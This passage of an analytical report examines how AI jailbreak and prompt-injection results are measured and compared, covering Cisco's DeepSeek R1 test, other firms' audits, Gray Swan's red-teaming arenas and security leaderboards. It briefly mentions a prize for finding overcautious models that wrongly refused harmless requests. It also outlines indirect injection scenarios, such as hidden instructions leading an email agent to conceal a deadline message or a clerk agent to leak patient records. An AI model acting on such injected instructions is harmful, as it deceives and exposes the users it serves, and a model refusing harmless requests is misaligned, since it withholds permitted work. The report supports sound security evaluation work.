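Cisco's January 2025 test used 50 requests drawn at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public collection. Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated algorithm that looked for a jailbreak for each request. Software then checked for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. All the models ran at temperature 0. Cisco defines the attack success rate as the percentage of requests for which it found a jailbreak, so the rate is per goal.

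DeepSeek's R1 had an attack success rate of 100%, compared with 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Cisco data reported in Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Meta's Llama 3.1 had a rate of 96%, according to Futurism.

A different draw of 50 requests would probably have given somewhat different rates. A 95% confidence interval shows how much difference to expect: a method that produces such intervals captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. For R1 the calculation is short. If the true rate were L, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be L^50. This chance falls to 2.5% when L is 0.929, so the interval runs from about 93% to 100%. The same reasoning, applied at both ends, gives the other intervals:

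| Model | Successes out of 50 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| OpenAI o1 | 13 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

R1 clearly did worse than o1 and Claude, but the test can't distinguish R1 from Llama or rank o1 against Claude. The pattern most favourable to o1 would be if both models faced the same 50 requests and Claude failed on every request that o1 failed on, plus five more. Even then, if the two models were equally secure, all five extra failures would fall on the same model one time in 16, which is more often than the usual 5% threshold allows.

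A firm would need about 330 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between attack success rates of 26% and 36%. Cisco spent less than $50 on its whole assessment. At the same cost per request, it could have used all 400 requests for under $400.

Cisco also suggested that R1's cheap training methods might have compromised its safety. The comparison offers little support for this, because Llama 3.1, a conventional model, did almost as badly.

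The intervals account only for chance in which requests were drawn, not for the choice of attack or judge, which can make a bigger difference. HarmBench is also part of HELM Safety, a set of tests run at Stanford. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports that R1 scored 0.47 there, where 1 is the best possible score. R1 therefore resisted about half the time in that test and never in Cisco's.

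Several accounts of the test got the rate wrong. Fortune (2025) described the 50 harmful requests as 50 common "jailbreak" prompts, and SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reported that every jailbreak attempt against R1 had worked. A per-goal rate of 100% doesn't mean that every attempt worked, since the algorithm may have failed several times before it succeeded. The think tank CSIS made a worse mistake in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, which said that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of harmful prompts and Google's Gemini 64%. Those were the shares on which the attack had succeeded.

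### What other firms reported for R1

Four other firms published tests of R1 at about the same time. *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025) reports the results from Qualys, a security company. Holistic AI published *DeepSeek R1 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit*, AppSOC published *Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model*, and Enkrypt AI (2025) issued a press release.

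| Firm | What it attacked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | R1 | Requests for which an algorithm found a jailbreak | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| AppSOC | "A version of" R1 | Failed jailbreak tests | 91% |
| Holistic AI | R1 | Fixed jailbreak prompts that worked | 25 of 37 (68%) |
| Qualys | A small Llama model trained to imitate R1 | Attacks that worked, from 18 known kinds | 58% of 885 |
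| Enkrypt AI | R1 | Harmful-content tests that got past the safeguards | 45% |

Qualys's figure is per attempt, and Qualys did not test R1 itself, but the result is still compatible with Cisco's 100%. If each attempt has a 58% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 99% of the time. That percentage would be lower if some requests were much harder than others.

Holistic AI used well-known jailbreak prompts and didn't adapt them to the model, which probably explains why o1 resisted all 37, while Cisco's attacks succeeded on 26% of its requests. Chance in which prompts were drawn is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% interval for 0 out of 37 ends at about 9% and Cisco's starts at 15%. The two firms may also have tested different versions of the model, since Cisco calls it o1 in one place and o1-preview in another.

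Holistic AI also reported that only 11% of R1's responses were unsafe. That rate covers 237 prompts, including 100 harmless ones and 100 harmful ones without a jailbreak. Of R1's 27 unsafe responses, 25 came from the jailbreak prompts. The other 200 prompts produced only two from R1, and all five of o1's. R1 was therefore no worse than o1 on prompts without a jailbreak, and a buyer who saw only the 11% would not know this.

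Enkrypt AI didn't say how many tests it ran, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for its 45%. Its headline claim was that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output. If that refers to the same tests, o1's rate was about 4%. Ratios like this depend heavily on the lower rate. In Cisco's test, R1 failed every time, but its attack success rate was still less than four times o1's.

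The choice of comparison also mattered for Enkrypt AI's finding that 83% of its bias tests on R1 succeeded. In its press release, the company described R1 as three times more biased than Claude 3 Opus, but left out the finding in its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) that GPT-4o and o1 showed similar bias to R1.

AppSOC ran about 6,400 tests on R1, and the failure rates ranged from 1.4% for leaking training data to 98.8% for creating malware, with a median of about 46%, according to Dark Reading. AppSOC also counted making things up as a failure, which R1 did in 81% of the relevant tests, but that is not a failure to resist an attack. AppSOC gave R1 an overall risk score of 8.3 out of 10. The score depends partly on where the publisher is based and how many people download the model, so it could change even if the model's behaviour didn't. AppSOC cautioned that its results might not hold for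 other versions of R1 or on other platforms.

All five firms sold AI security products or services. They used different methods and all concluded that R1 was easy to jailbreak, which makes that conclusion more credible than any one of the percentages.

### Single-turn and multi-turn tests

Most of these tests sent a model one prompt and judged one answer. Real attackers can continue the conversation and adapt to what the model says. In May 2026, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, reported Cisco's tests of 15 closed models in both ways. The single-turn test used 2,006 prompts per model, or 30,090 in total. The multi-turn test had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. The two tests ordered the models very differently:

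| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

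The other four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) had single-turn rates of at most 3.64% and multi-turn rates between 12.97% and 16.20%. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%, about half that of the full GPT-5.4.

Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning had nearly the same single-turn attack success rate, so a buyer who compared only single-turn results would have had no reason to prefer either. But in multi-turn attacks, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok without reasoning had the highest. Turning reasoning on halved Grok's multi-turn rate.

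The effect of the extra turns themselves is harder to determine. Conley and Chang call GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68% a ninefold increase. But an attacker with several turns can always stop after the first, so adding turns to the same attacks should not make them less successful. Yet the rates for all three Nova models fell by more than 26 percentage points. The two tests must therefore have differed in more than the number of turns, probably in the requests and the style of attack. The report's main conclusion still holds, because it requires only that one test doesn't predict the other.

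With 2,006 prompts per model, the single-turn margins of error are at most 2.11 percentage points. The multi-turn test averaged only about 466 attacks per model, so a rate of 12% has a margin of about 3 points. Six of the models had multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 13.53%, too close to rank. The true margin may be larger, because there were nearly five attacks per conversation, and attacks in the same conversation may tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the effective sample would be about 97 conversations per model and the margin would be over 6 points.

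Cisco chose its prompts partly because they had worked well before, so the rates don't estimate what ordinary attackers would achieve. It also tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. These choices matter more for the rates themselves than for comparisons between models in the same test.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, set two conditions for comparing rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial, where a higher survival rate after two years on a new drug than after three years on an old one does not show that the new drug is better. Comparing the best of 392 answers with a single answer is the same kind of mistake, and a larger sample would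 not fix it.

The second condition fails when the requests are not really harmful or the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another. Using the same judge for both models is not enough, as the 46% and 60% example shows.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published in October 2026, reports an experiment in which changing only the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

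The conditions, applied strictly, rule out most comparisons between rates from different testing firms. Cisco's 100% for R1 and FAR.AI's 98% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro don't show that DeepSeek made no progress between the two models, because the requests, attacks and judges were all different. FAR.AI's finding that an old public jailbreak still worked on the new model is better evidence on that point.

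Comparisons within one test are safer, especially when the gap is large. Judge error alone could explain why R1 scored 100% and o1 scored 26% only if the judge accepted almost every failed attack on R1 but rejected most of those on o1, and the people checking the jailbreaks missed it. Far fewer errors could explain a gap of two or three points.

Chouldechova and colleagues also accept that a single successful attack can be worth reporting without any percentage.

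### What to print beside a rate

They recommend that testers define what they are measuring, make sure the requests are really harmful, and report the judge's performance separately for each model and attack. For a testing firm's blog post, a reasonable minimum is six items. Cisco's R1 post supplied some of them:

| What to print | What Cisco's R1 post gave |
|---|---|
| The count behind the rate, whether it is per attempt or per goal, and a 95% interval | A per-goal rate and 50 requests, but no interval |
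| The number of attempts allowed per goal, and when the attacker stopped | Neither |
| Where the requests came from, and the rate for plain requests with the same number of attempts | A random draw from HarmBench, but no plain rate |
| The exact model version, settings, active safeguards and test date | Temperature 0, but two names for the o1 model and no test date |
| The general kind of attack, and whether it adapted to each model | An automated jailbreaking algorithm |
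| Who judged the answers, and how often the judge was wrong on a hand-checked sample for each model | Software with human checks, but no error rates |

Cisco could probably have filled most of these gaps from its own records. None of the six items requires a firm to publish a working attack.

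## Reading the results of a public attack arena

An arena's attack success rate depends on the contest's rules as well as the models. Gray Swan has published detailed results for two of its contests. In the first, held in spring 2025, attackers got every model to do every forbidden thing on the list, although only 1.47% to 6.49% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

### How a contest runs

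The organisers first choose the models and the forbidden behaviours, which are specific things a contestant must make a model do. The 2025 contest, which Gray Swan ran with AISI from March 8 to April 6, had 22 models and 44 behaviours. The models worked as agents with simulated tools. In one task, a medical clerk agent had to keep patients' records private, and the contestant had to make it reveal another patient's record. For some behaviours contestants chatted with the agent directly, and for others they hid instructions in material the agent would read.

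Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* released new behaviours in four waves, roughly a week apart, which gave latecomers a chance to win. Each model had a code name, and under the rules contestants could be disqualified for trying to identify one. Code names keep contestants from going straight for the most famous brand and let labs enter unreleased models, but contestants still soon find out which models are easy to break.

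AI judges ruled on each submission immediately, and contestants who disagreed could appeal to experts at AISI. Appeals correct only wrongly rejected breaks, since contestants don't appeal when a failed attack is accepted. Government experts also helped calibrate the AI judges, which should have reduced the number of wrongly accepted breaks, but the published results don't include an error rate.

The $171,800 in prizes rewarded several different things:

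| Prize | Amount | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings by number of breaks | $86,000 | Covering as many models and behaviours as possible |
| A pool shared equally among breaks | $45,000 | Collecting easy breaks quickly |
| First person to break a model on all of a wave's behaviours | $25,800 | Racing, and finishing off the hard cases |
| Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused | $10,000 | Finding overcautious models |
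| First break by a newcomer | $5,000 | Bringing in beginners |

A contestant could score only once for each behaviour on each model, and speed broke ties. Gray Swan (2025) reported that the top five contestants all finished with 924 breaks. That is 21 × 44, so they had probably broken every model on every behaviour, and their order shows only who was faster. The top ten won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. A testing firm that hires from the top of such a ranking would know that the top five are all good, but not which of them would do best against a harder model.

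After the contest, the sponsoring labs received the full set of attacks. Gray Swan had promised contestants that it wouldn't train its own defences on them. But it also sells labs an automated attack tool called Shade, and it uses techniques from its arena to train that tool, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models (models anyone can download).

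### What 1.8 million attempts showed

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which some 62,000 succeeded. Here are six of the 22 models, with the number of attempts an attacker would need if every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success:

| Model | Breaks | Attempts | Success rate | Attempts for a 50% chance of a break | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
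| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% | 47 | 203 |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% | 29 | 123 |
| o3 | 349 | 13,958 | 2.50% | 28 | 119 |
| Grok 2 | 3,470 | 83,715 | 4.15% | 17 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3,380 | 57,382 | 5.89% | 12 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% | 11 | 45 |

The low rates are compatible with attackers having broken every model on every behaviour. Even the most resistant model faced about 2,500 attempts per behaviour, of which an average of about 37 succeeded. If only one attempt in 1,000 had worked on a behaviour, 2,500 independent attempts would still have had a 92% chance of at least one success. With this many attempts, knowing that every model broke is little help in comparing them, and the per-attempt rates are more informative.

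But real attempts are not independent. Contestants read each reply and revise the attack, so their tenth attempt is often better than their first. When an attack works, they try it on the next model. Skill also varies a lot. The ten best of almost 2,000 contestants made at least 14% of all the breaks. A skilled attacker might need far fewer than 47 attempts against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while a beginner might still not succeed after 500.

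The scoring rule also affects the rates. A second break of the same behaviour on the same model earned no points, so contestants had reason to move on from easy targets and keep working on hard ones. Suppose attempts to elicit one behaviour from a model succeed half the time, attempts to elicit another succeed 1% of the time, and contestants try each until they succeed. They will need about 2 attempts for the easy one and 100 for the hard one, so the success rate will be 2 out of 102, or about 2%. A test that made equal numbers of attempts at both would measure 25.5%. A contest rate can therefore look reassuringly low next to the rate from a fixed test of the same model. The scoring rule may also partly explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, attracted 118,905 attempts and Llama 3.1 405B only 57,382.

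A model's attack success rate can also depend on when it enters the contest. OpenAI's o3 joined late, when contestants already had attacks that worked on other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, warns that this may have inflated o3's rate.

The paper also reports that hidden instructions worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The overall rate in that comparison is 12.7%, nearly twice the rate of the weakest model in the published ranking, so it must have a different denominator, which the paper doesn't explain. The gap between the two kinds of attack is large enough to take seriously, but the 27.1% isn't comparable with the 1.47% or the 6.49%.

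At the labs' request, seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous after the contest, with rates from 2.99% to 4.64%. The paper lists Google DeepMind and Amazon among the developers, but none of the 15 named models is theirs, so the seven must include models from both. A buyer therefore could not use the ranking to choose between Google's models and Anthropic's.

### Attacks that work on several models

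The researchers then checked attacks with a stricter AI judge and selected up to five strong ones for each behaviour and model, for a total of 4,700. They ran these on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. One attack per behaviour succeeded for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, the share rose to nearly 100% for most models.

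These shares are much higher than the contest rates because the selection contained only attacks that had already worked somewhere. They are a better guide to the risk from an attacker who starts with a good collection of attacks than from one who starts with nothing. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published in December 2025, Gray Swan researcher Zou (2025) said that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over to other models, depending on the model.

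Attacks that beat the more resistant models worked on the widest range of models, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A company that uses one model to back up another from the same developer may therefore get less protection than it expects.

### The 2026 contest on hidden instructions

Gray Swan's next large results came in March 2026, from a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models using only indirect prompt injections, across 41 scenarios in which agents used tools such as email, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

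To succeed, an attacker generally had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an assistant that was checking for urgent email to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge scored its final reply. Seven scenarios used only the software check, so concealment apparently didn't count in them.

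The organisers did more than in 2025 to spread attackers' effort evenly across the models. Each participant saw the models under different random names and started with an effectively random one selected. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). OpenAI's GPT-5 models also did notably better than most. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially weak in computer-use scenarios, where its rate was 16.2%, but it would have come last even without them.

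The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The published rates divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% for the whole contest. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. The published rates count an attack that worked as a failure if the participant didn't submit it.

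Gray Swan's own summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), stresses that no model was immune, meaning that each model failed at least once. This is a weaker result than in 2025, when every model failed on every behaviour. Attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the two main waves, but Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13.

Those 13 scenarios also show that an average chance of success can mislead. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario, and 24 of the 37 scenarios remained unbroken. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, only about 7 would have. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others or received far fewer attempts. A company that deploys the model would want to know which of its own tasks resemble the 13 that were broken.

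### What CAISI's analysis adds

CAISI, the US government's testing body, contributed to the method of analysis and described the results on its research blog. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI emphasised that the models differed sharply and that the differences did not consistently follow capability. It concluded that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of models they might adopt. CAISI staff co-wrote the paper and the post draws on the same data, so it does not independently confirm the results.

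Dziemian made the point about capability more strongly, under the heading "Smarter ≠ safer". The correlation between a model's science score and attackers' success rate was −0.31, about as weak a relation as Davies reported. With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the true relation could be fairly strong. Within families, the more capable models resisted attacks better, as with the three Claude models.

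CAISI also drew attention to how attacks carried over. After the contest, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on all 13 models and two others. The share that worked was:

| Model | Share of the selected attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (not in the contest) | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning (not in the contest) | 35% |
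| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |

Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. These results support Dziemian's warning that an attacker who can break the strongest model can probably break the rest. But the selection included only 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, and participants may have adapted those from attacks that already worked elsewhere.

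The drop from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro suggests real progress but probably overstates it. Many of the attacks were selected because they had worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none had been written for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Why people find more than a fixed list does

The best reason to run an arena is that people adapt their attacks. A fixed list of attacks becomes less useful once developers have seen it, and a model may resist the exact wording of an attack but not a slight variation. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated common robustness tests, scoring too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

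Reflection's tests of its model Beam show how much an attacker's ability to adapt can matter, although the adaptive attacker here was software. In the company's own test, an attacker using one fixed message hijacked the agent in 3.1% of 949 episodes. Adding a short protective instruction reduced the rate to 0.3%. Gray Swan's Shade tool, which could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario and adjust its attacks based on the replies, still succeeded in most of its prompt injection scenarios. The scenarios and the surrounding software differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who saw only the 0.3% would get far too favourable a picture of Beam's security.

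People can also find weaknesses that nobody thought to list. In the 2026 contest, one attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. One participant contributed all 63 of its variants. Finding such a template is valuable to a lab because fixing one weakness might stop dozens of attacks.

The number of breaks is a poor measure of the number of weaknesses. The researchers removed exact duplicates from the data, but a copy with one changed character would still count as a new attack. Dziemian reported that breaks continued at a steady rate. This shows that attackers could keep succeeding, but they may have been reusing the same methods.

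Evidence from automated tools suggests that a large number of working attacks may come from only a few distinct methods. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which one tool collected 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another collected 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tested both versions with attacks they had not been trained on. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other version in 11. The researchers think the tools were mostly rewording a few tricks. The sample is small, and contestants may be more inventive than these tools, but a firm that advertises thousands of breaks should also publish how many distinct methods it found.

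### Who enters, and what they try

Contestants are people who heard about the contest, had time for it and wanted the money, the practice or a job, so they are not a random sample of attackers. The 2025 rules also banned automation and kept contestants from sharing breaks until 30 days after the contest. Criminals face neither restriction, but few of them would get instant feedback from a judge and a month of free access to 22 models. The results may therefore overstate the danger from a casual attacker and understate the danger from an organised group.

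Contestants work toward whatever wins the prize, which sometimes has little to do with harm. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the person with the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200, and others could take the prize by finding a shorter one. Contestants therefore had a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked, although a real attacker would rarely care about its length. The resulting data would be better for studying how little text an attack needs than for estimating how often a typical attack succeeds.

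Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. But they attribute the differences between models to the models themselves, because the number of people attacking a model showed no clear relation to the attack success rate. This reasoning is more reassuring for large gaps, such as 0.5% against 8.5%, than for small ones, because two models can each have 150 attackers but get different numbers of attempts from the best five.

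Chance also affects the ranking. The researchers ran each attack only once, and when they later repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed. An attack that succeeded by luck counts as much as one that works every time.

### How closely the contest resembles a real product

The 2026 contest gave attackers advantages they would rarely have in practice. They could see the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for attacks that get one chance. They didn't test attacks that unfold over several steps, which might do better.

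The organisers also asked vendors to turn off any filters that normally came with their APIs, to measure the models alone, and turned reasoning off for most of the models. Kimi K2 resisted the selected attacks somewhat better with reasoning on, so some models might have done better in the mode their customers use.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn in October 2026 that public arena models have their guardrails on. He may have meant only the models' own safety training, or the practice may have changed since the earlier contest. A lab whose product has such filters can truthfully reply to the 2026 results that the contestants never faced them.

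The realism of a scenario probably affects how often attacks succeed, even when the protections stay the same. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time when agents used simulated tools, but 2.51% of the time in the coding scenarios, which the organisers built from records of real coding sessions. The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios looked more like the material in the models' safety training. If so, contests with artificial scenarios may make agents look more vulnerable than they are in real work. But the scenarios also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

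### The $300,000 contest and a shrinking pool of attackers

Gray Swan had planned to repeat the contest every quarter, and in 2026 it ran further rounds in April, June, July and August. In October it relaunched the arena with its largest contest yet, the $300,000 Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which released scenarios until November 2. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this contest targeted production agent harnesses, the software that runs agents in products. This should make its results more relevant to buyers than those of the earlier contests.

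By December 1, Gray Swan had posted no results on its news page. That isn't suspicious, since the first results of the 2025 contest took 33 days to appear and the paper took longer. Until the results come out, the prize money and sponsor list show only that labs wanted the attacks, not how well any model resisted them.

The relaunch was partly a response to this work becoming harder, which has left fewer people both able and willing to do it. Fredrikson told Kahn that in the first contest, in 2024, attackers often broke open-source Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but attackers usually broke them within about a day. Labs have since made their models much more robust, and attacks on agents demand more technical skill. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

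Gray Swan has a commercial interest in saying that skilled attackers are scarce, because it sells access to them. Attendance at its contests doesn't show whether they are. The 2024 contest had 631 participants, the spring 2025 contest almost 2,000 and the contest published in March 2026 had 464, but the last offered less than a quarter of the 2025 prize money and was harder to enter without experience. Other evidence supports the claim that models have improved. Zou said in late 2025 that some recent models were making "incredible progress" on this kind of test.

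If the pool of attackers is shrinking, future results will be harder to interpret. A lower success rate could mean the models are better or the best attackers have stopped entering. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 rates can't settle which, because the tasks and scoring also differed. Gray Swan could help by including one old model, unchanged, in every contest. If attackers break the old model as often as before but the new ones less often, the new models are probably more resistant.

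### Game-style arenas

Success is easier to judge in Lakera's password game, Gandalf, than in Gray Swan's contests, because the player either gets the password or doesn't. The game also collects far more attacks, since many people play it for fun.

Security companies also run paid contests in a similar style. CrowdStrike offered $100,000 in a game scheduled for September 2026, with three acts that unlocked one after another, according to its *Agents of Chaos*. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, held from December 2024 to February 2025, also had levels, with more points for the harder ones. It was meant to test specific defences, according to MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), a post from the company's security response team. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) published the attacks as an open dataset, so outsiders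 can study them, which they can't do with most of Gray Swan's data.

Games like these supply attacks for training filters and can also show which defences stop the most players. Comparing success rates between levels is risky, though, because only people who beat the early levels reach the later ones. A strong defence on a late level therefore faces better attackers and may look weaker than it is. A fair comparison would assign players to defences at random. Gandalf's data also can't rank frontier models, because persuading a model to reveal a password is weak evidence of whether an agent would leak a patient's records or help with a cyberattack.

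## Reading a security leaderboard

The host of a security leaderboard chooses which models to rank, which attacks to run and how to score the results, whereas contestants in an arena choose which attacks to try. Two honest hosts can therefore rank the same models differently, and a model's score can change a lot even if the model itself hasn't changed.

### The choices behind a ranking

An early leaderboard from the data company Scale AI shows how much a ranking depends on the test's design. According to the company's *Adversarial Robustness*, ten full-time red teamers wrote 1,000 prompts, each meant to draw a harmful answer in a single message. Human reviewers read the models' answers, and an answer counted as highly harmful only if three safety specialists independently agreed. The model with the fewest highly harmful answers ranked first.

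The ranking depended partly on how Scale AI defined harm. It classed writing a phishing email as a lesser harm and didn't count it. The red teamers had also practised mostly on three models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale AI acknowledged that this could have helped those models, because their developers might have seen earlier attacks, or hurt them, because the red teamers knew their weaknesses.

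Of the eight models in the final standings, Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 8 violations and GPT-4o came last with 67. The top five had between 8 and 16 violations, with margins of error of 8 to 10, so their order means little. Scale AI now lists the board under "Legacy". It last updated the page in July 2025, and all the models on it date from 2024.

A host must also decide whether to publish its test prompts. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes Scale AI as a private evaluator, meaning one that hides some or all of its method. Labs can't easily train a model on hidden prompts, but outsiders have to trust the host to choose fair ones. Scale AI also gave the labs, but not the public, figures on which tactics worked against each model.

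Lakera's b3 benchmark, by contrast, is public. Lakera and AISI built it to test the models inside AI agents, according to Lakera's *The Backbone Breaker Benchmark*. Bazinska et al. (2026), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, based b3 on a collection of 194,331 crowdsourced attacks, tested 34 models with it, and released the benchmark, dataset and code. Anyone can check the results, but a lab can also train on the attacks.

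Leaderboards differ even on whether a high or low score is better. Lakera's *AI Model Risk Index* rates from 0 to 100 how well each model keeps to its role when someone attacks it directly or hides instructions in a document. A low score is good on this index, whereas a high score is good on the F5 and Cisco leaderboards.

### F5's monthly scores

F5 took over two leaderboards when it bought CalypsoAI. The Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) covers common jailbreaks and prompt injections, and the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) covers sustained, multi-step attacks, as F5's *AI attack surface* explains. Both scores run from 0 to 100. According to F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards*, the firm tests the most popular models and those its customers use, and adds more than 10,000 attack prompts to its library every month.

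In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest CASI score, 98.01, and Grok 4.5 the lowest, 45.20, according to F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026). On the newest version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Claude Sonnet 5 leads with 98.00, followed by Claude Haiku 5.5 with 94.61 and Grok 4.7 with 93.31. Claude Fable 5.1 is seventh with 92.30, but the models in third to ninth place are within 1.6 points of one another. F5 lists Grok 4.7 at "High" and Fable 5.1 at "Max Effort", so a customer who uses a cheaper setting may get a different level of security.

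New attacks keep labs from preparing for a fixed test, but they also make one month's scores hard to compare with the next. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), an archive of monthly tables, gives these CASI scores for four models that stayed in the top ten:

| Model | May 2026 | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |
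| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |

All seven models that were in both the May and June top tens lost points in June, and all six that were in both the July and August top tens gained points in August. Most likely, the test got harder and then easier. Qwen3.5-397B's score fell by about 15 points and then recovered. It is an open-weight model, so its developer can't alter a copy that someone else is running, which means F5 must have changed the test or the way it ran the model.

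F5 interprets these movements as changes in the models. In June it described the Qwen family's decline as the steepest of any family, and in July it credited GPT-5.5 with the most dramatic improvement. The ranks are more informative here than the scores. For example, Qwen3.5-397B ranked fifth in both May and June, and sixth in July and August.

Some score changes are probably too large to be explained by a slightly different set of attacks. F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July and 70.28 in August. F5 then presented Grok 4.5, which scored 45.20, as a big step down from its predecessor, though it would have looked like a big step up from the July score. Comparing the two models' August scores is the right method, but a buyer should want to know why the older model gained 54 points. xAI may have changed the hosted model. When another Grok model improved sharply in April, F5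 noted that a rewritten system prompt might be the reason, and that xAI could change it again.

A model can also score well because it is too weak to follow a complicated attack. CalypsoAI gave this explanation in September 2025, when the smallest GPT-5 model had a better CASI score than the largest. In August 2026, Microsoft's small Phi-4 ranked seventh on the ARS board, although it averaged only 4.9% on F5's capability measure. F5 lists capability beside security, so a buyer can spot such cases. The pattern does not always hold. Fable 5 led the August CASI board in both security and capability, and Bazinska et al. found no correlation between size and security.

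### Cisco's combined score

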